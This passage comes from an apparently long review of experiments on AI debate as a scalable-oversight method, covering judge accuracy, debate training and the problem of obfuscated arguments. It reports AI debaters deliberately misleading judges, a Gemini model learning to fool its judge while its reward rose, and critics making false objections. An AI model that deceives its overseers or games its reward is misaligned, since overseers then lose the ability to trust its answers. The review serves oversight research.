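Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which their best judge chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about artificial logic puzzles, the study's closest match to a conjunctive argument. In 11 of those 12, the judge made a logical mistake, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, which an honest debater can't do when the argument is obfuscated.

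The other twelve debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. Human debaters had used the same tactic in 2019, and Barnes and colleagues had introduced cross-examination to stop it. But Kenton and colleagues left cross-examination for future work.

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. In the theory, the number of rounds limits how far down the argument tree a debate can go, so either these arguments had no deeper levels to explore or the models didn't explore them.

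Debate helped most clearly when the AI could choose which answer to defend. On the text questions with nothing hidden, it chose the right answer 84% of the time. In consultancy, judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, they rejected far more of its wrong answers and accepted slightly fewer of its right ones. This trade-off is good for training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

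### Arithmetic, programs and puzzles

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured how much more a judge believes an AI arguing for the truth than one arguing for a falsehood. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the debaters were larger models, some with a calculator. They debated 100 school word problems. By the paper's formula, the score is twice the average gap in the judge's belief, with a maximum of 2.

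| Protocol | Score | Gap in the judge's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 percentage points |
| Direct judging | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, and no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

The judge was much easier to mislead when it could question the AI, so debate's advantage over consultancy is weak evidence for debate here. Debate's lead over direct judging was under ten points. Word problems are conjunctive, since one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, but they have few enough steps that a debater can redo them all. Extra turns again made no difference, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say the problems may have been too simple for turns to matter.

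Elasky and colleagues used harder problems: 976 from programming competitions and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. One AI wrote a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. The table gives the gain over open consultancy, in percentage points, on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally.

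| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4, not significant |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

Debate produced a large gain on the same programming problems with one pair of models and none with two others, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct consultancy verdicts that the researchers reviewed, but in only 16–31% once a critic had spoken. This explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but it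 is based on five pairs of models and needs more tests.

A single bug can make a program fail, so this experiment comes closer to the disputed class of arguments. Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscation doesn't directly apply to their protocol, because the theory assumes a different structure and specific limits on the debaters' computing power. They are right about the theorems, but a critic can still suspect a bug without knowing where it is, as with the giant function that Brown-Cohen and Irving described. Most of the critics' mistakes were failures to object to wrong solutions, but Elasky and colleagues didn't separate critics who suspected nothing from those who suspected a flaw and couldn't find it.

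The debaters' replies to each other made little difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges of full debates 94–99% of the time. Bugs are usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out, so these problems were a good way to test whether a critic can find errors, but they gave little evidence about whether a long exchange can narrow down a dispute.

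Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, varied the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system instead of the task. They used four games (debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over hidden weaknesses in code, and a war game) and measured the gap in Elo, the rating system from chess. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but in every game the overseer succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. These results are a reason for caution about relying on much weaker judges. They don't show what kind of argument defeats such judges, so they neither support nor weaken the prediction about obfuscation.

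### Human judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments little known to the public, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, in three turns of up to 100 words.

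Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Accuracy started below 50% partly because the researchers had recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about the general topic. Consultancy barely changed accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave confident people more weight, debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate with one another did not raise accuracy further.

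Judging the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Using a cheap AI judge to predict what people would decide is therefore risky, even if the subject and the debaters stay the same.

The statements in this study were mostly matters of fact, such as whether safety concerns about mirror life exist. A debater with 300 words can't build a long argument for such a claim, and the judge can't check the claim independently, so the judge has to decide which account is more plausible. The study is therefore a fair test of whether debate can correct false beliefs, but it has little bearing on what happens when an argument contains one hidden error.

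### Training the debaters

The theory is about AIs that have learned to play the debate game well, while the experiments above mostly used models that followed instructions to debate. A trained debater could discover tactics that an untrained one wouldn't try.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports the most encouraging training result so far. A team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in a difficult American school mathematics competition. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the test problems by itself and didn't change during training.

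| How the model was trained | Best accuracy on the test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critic had spoken | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of what the developers lost by not using the correct answers. It also kept accuracy near its peak, whereas the model trained without a critic learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

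In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a complicated error. When the judge was even weaker, the model learned to fool it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for the difference. This is one of the few experiments in which an extra turn helped.

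The DeepMind team summarise two other studies from 2026 with less favourable results. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment on easier mathematics. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. Gould and colleagues imitated training by picking the best of several candidate critiques. They found that a critic improved accuracy but optimising it further added little.

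A solution to a competition problem usually fails if one step is wrong, and training a solver to win can reward it for hiding mistakes. The judge's steady performance suggests that the DeepMind solver didn't learn to hide them from its critic. But the critic could read the entire solution, so this experiment is closer to doubly-efficient debate, where obfuscation isn't expected. Recursive protocols, which leave most of the argument unwritten, need to be tested separately.

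### Training on prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou made the first attempt at such a test. They trained small Llama models on prover-estimator debate, using QuALITY questions. Their main runs used a model with one billion parameters, and they also tried models with three and eight billion. Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator, began as copies of the same model. Each debate started from Alice's claim that a particular answer was correct. When the debate reached a simple statement, a larger model (GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) replaced the human judge. It checked the statement several times, and the majority verdict counted as the truth.

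After each batch of debates, Guan and Hou adjusted Bob to bring his probabilities closer to the larger model's verdicts. They scored him by the squared difference between his probability and the truth (the Brier score, where lower is better). After every fifth batch, they adjusted Alice by reinforcement learning. They rewarded her for finding subclaims that Bob had misjudged and for splits that led to correct answers, and penalised her for drifting far from the original model.

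Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no upward trend, and his Brier score also fluctuated. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and a standard measure of how far she had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou say that an untrained copy of Alice would probably have done about as well. The larger models showed the same pattern.

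A transcript from the three-billion-parameter model helps explain this. Alice's first subclaim didn't represent the claim it was meant to support, and the next one wasn't directly connected to the first. Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although he could read the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, and that larger models or a more faithful set-up would not be enough to fix it. They think rewards that make honesty the best strategy in theory don't lead models that learn by small adjustments to adopt that strategy. This is a serious possibility, because the theorem proves that a good Bob exists but not that training will find him.

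The paper's evidence fits the simpler explanation that learning never properly started at least as well. The main runs lasted up to 100 batches, so Alice received at most 20 adjustments. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to get through 120 batches, enough for 24 adjustments. Alice's behaviour barely changed, so Alice can't have learned much about exploiting Bob's weaknesses, although the abstract reports that the AIs learned to do so.

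Guan and Hou acknowledge several of these problems. Their hardware limited them to small models, they kept the debate trees shallow, and they gave Alice no direct feedback on whether her subclaims were relevant. They also describe two comparison systems, a model that answers directly and an older form of debate, but report no results for either. Without those results, nobody can tell whether the prover-estimator rules caused the failure or models this small would have failed under any rules.

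The set-up also departed from the theory. Guan and Hou represented stability by checking the final statement several times, which makes the verdict on that statement more reliable but leaves the argument above it as fragile as before.

The experiment provides no evidence either way on obfuscation. Guan and Hou built no arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure whether any occurred, and they acknowledge that shallow trees exclude most of the cases where the problem would arise. They did show that small models struggle to split a claim about a story into relevant parts, a step that every recursive protocol requires.

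They propose fixing the problems in stages. Researchers would first make the final verdicts reliable and collect a set of sensible splits, then train Bob alone until his probabilities are accurate. Next they would train both AIs together, and they would test obfuscation last. This plan assumes that better components might make the protocol learnable, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the structural claim.

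### Whether the experiments could have detected obfuscation

In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving wrote that the experiments since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. In statistics, an underpowered study is too small to reliably detect an effect, but "various ways" suggests that Irving meant more than the number of questions.

Small question sets are part of the problem. With 128 questions and accuracy around 70%, chance can produce a gap of 11 percentage points between two protocols. If an obfuscated argument decided one debate in 20, accuracy would fall by at most five points, which a study of that size would usually miss on any one task. Pooling tasks helps, but it mixes questions where obfuscation might occur with questions where it can't.

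The word limits make it likely that none of the debates contained such an argument, in which case more questions wouldn't help. Three turns of 150 words give a debater 450 words, or about 22 statements of 20 words each. An opponent can read all 22. Even an opponent who checked one statement at random would find a single false one about once in 22 debates, so by Barnes and Christiano's test an argument of this length is small enough to trust. Their honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 statements and was still unfinished.

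The dishonest debaters may also have been too weak. In 2020 they were people who practised and looked for loopholes. Kenton and colleagues note that their AI debaters' training had aimed partly at honesty, which may have made them worse at defending false answers. No experimenter reports teaching a debater to construct obfuscated arguments by Barnes and Christiano's method.

Irving's criticism therefore holds for the experiments he had in mind, and mostly for those of 2026 too. The DeepMind experiment is a partial exception, because its solver trained against a critic and so had an incentive to look for hidden mistakes. But the criticism also applies to the case that obfuscation is a problem for debate, which is no stronger than it was in 2020 because nobody has since measured how often an honest debater fails to find the flaw.

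### Longer debates and harder questions

Barnes instead proposed holding fewer, deeper debates before well-trained judges, and requiring the right answer "with very high reliability" rather than a significant gain over a baseline.

The arithmetic supports her argument. Researchers need about 900 debates with each protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in judges' accuracy from 80% to 85%. They need only 29 debates to show with 95% confidence that judges are right more than 90% of the time, which was the target in 2019, if the judges get every one right. With so few debates, researchers could spend a day or more on each.

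A result can also pass one standard and fail the other. Carro and colleagues found a statistically significant gain from debate, but more than 40% of the judges still chose the wrong statement, so the protocol failed by Barnes's standard.

Twenty-nine correct verdicts would show only that debate works on those questions against those dishonest debaters. A convincing test would need debaters with time and a strong incentive to deceive, and questions whose arguments are too long to write out. Researchers would also have to test the judges without a debate, because a judge who already knew the answers would score well too. Barnes and Christiano's 2020 screening test served this purpose by excluding people who found the physics easy.

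Irving hoped to build datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou say such a dataset should contain deep argument trees, hidden flaws, and some branches that are much harder to check than others. Researchers could then record how often an honest debater picks the branch with the flaw. This rate matters more than the judge's overall accuracy because it determines how often a debate would reach a flaw deep in the tree.

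Pfau's "proof advice" questions, about whether a hidden textbook proof uses a particular theorem, instead test how often an honest debater can find a stable argument. Suppose the textbook proves that there are infinitely many primes. In Euclid's proof, you suppose that a list contains every prime, multiply the primes together and add one. Another correct proof shows that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ..., taken over all the primes, grows without limit. A dishonest debater can present whichever proof the book doesn't use, and every line of it will be true.

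Researchers let debaters use checked quotations with QuALITY, but they couldn't do so here, because one line from the book would settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue that a proof is the natural choice, perhaps by citing the level of the book, the theorems in earlier chapters and the length of each proof. Interpreting any of this evidence requires a sense of how textbook authors choose proofs, so a judge who lacks that sense could misread all three.
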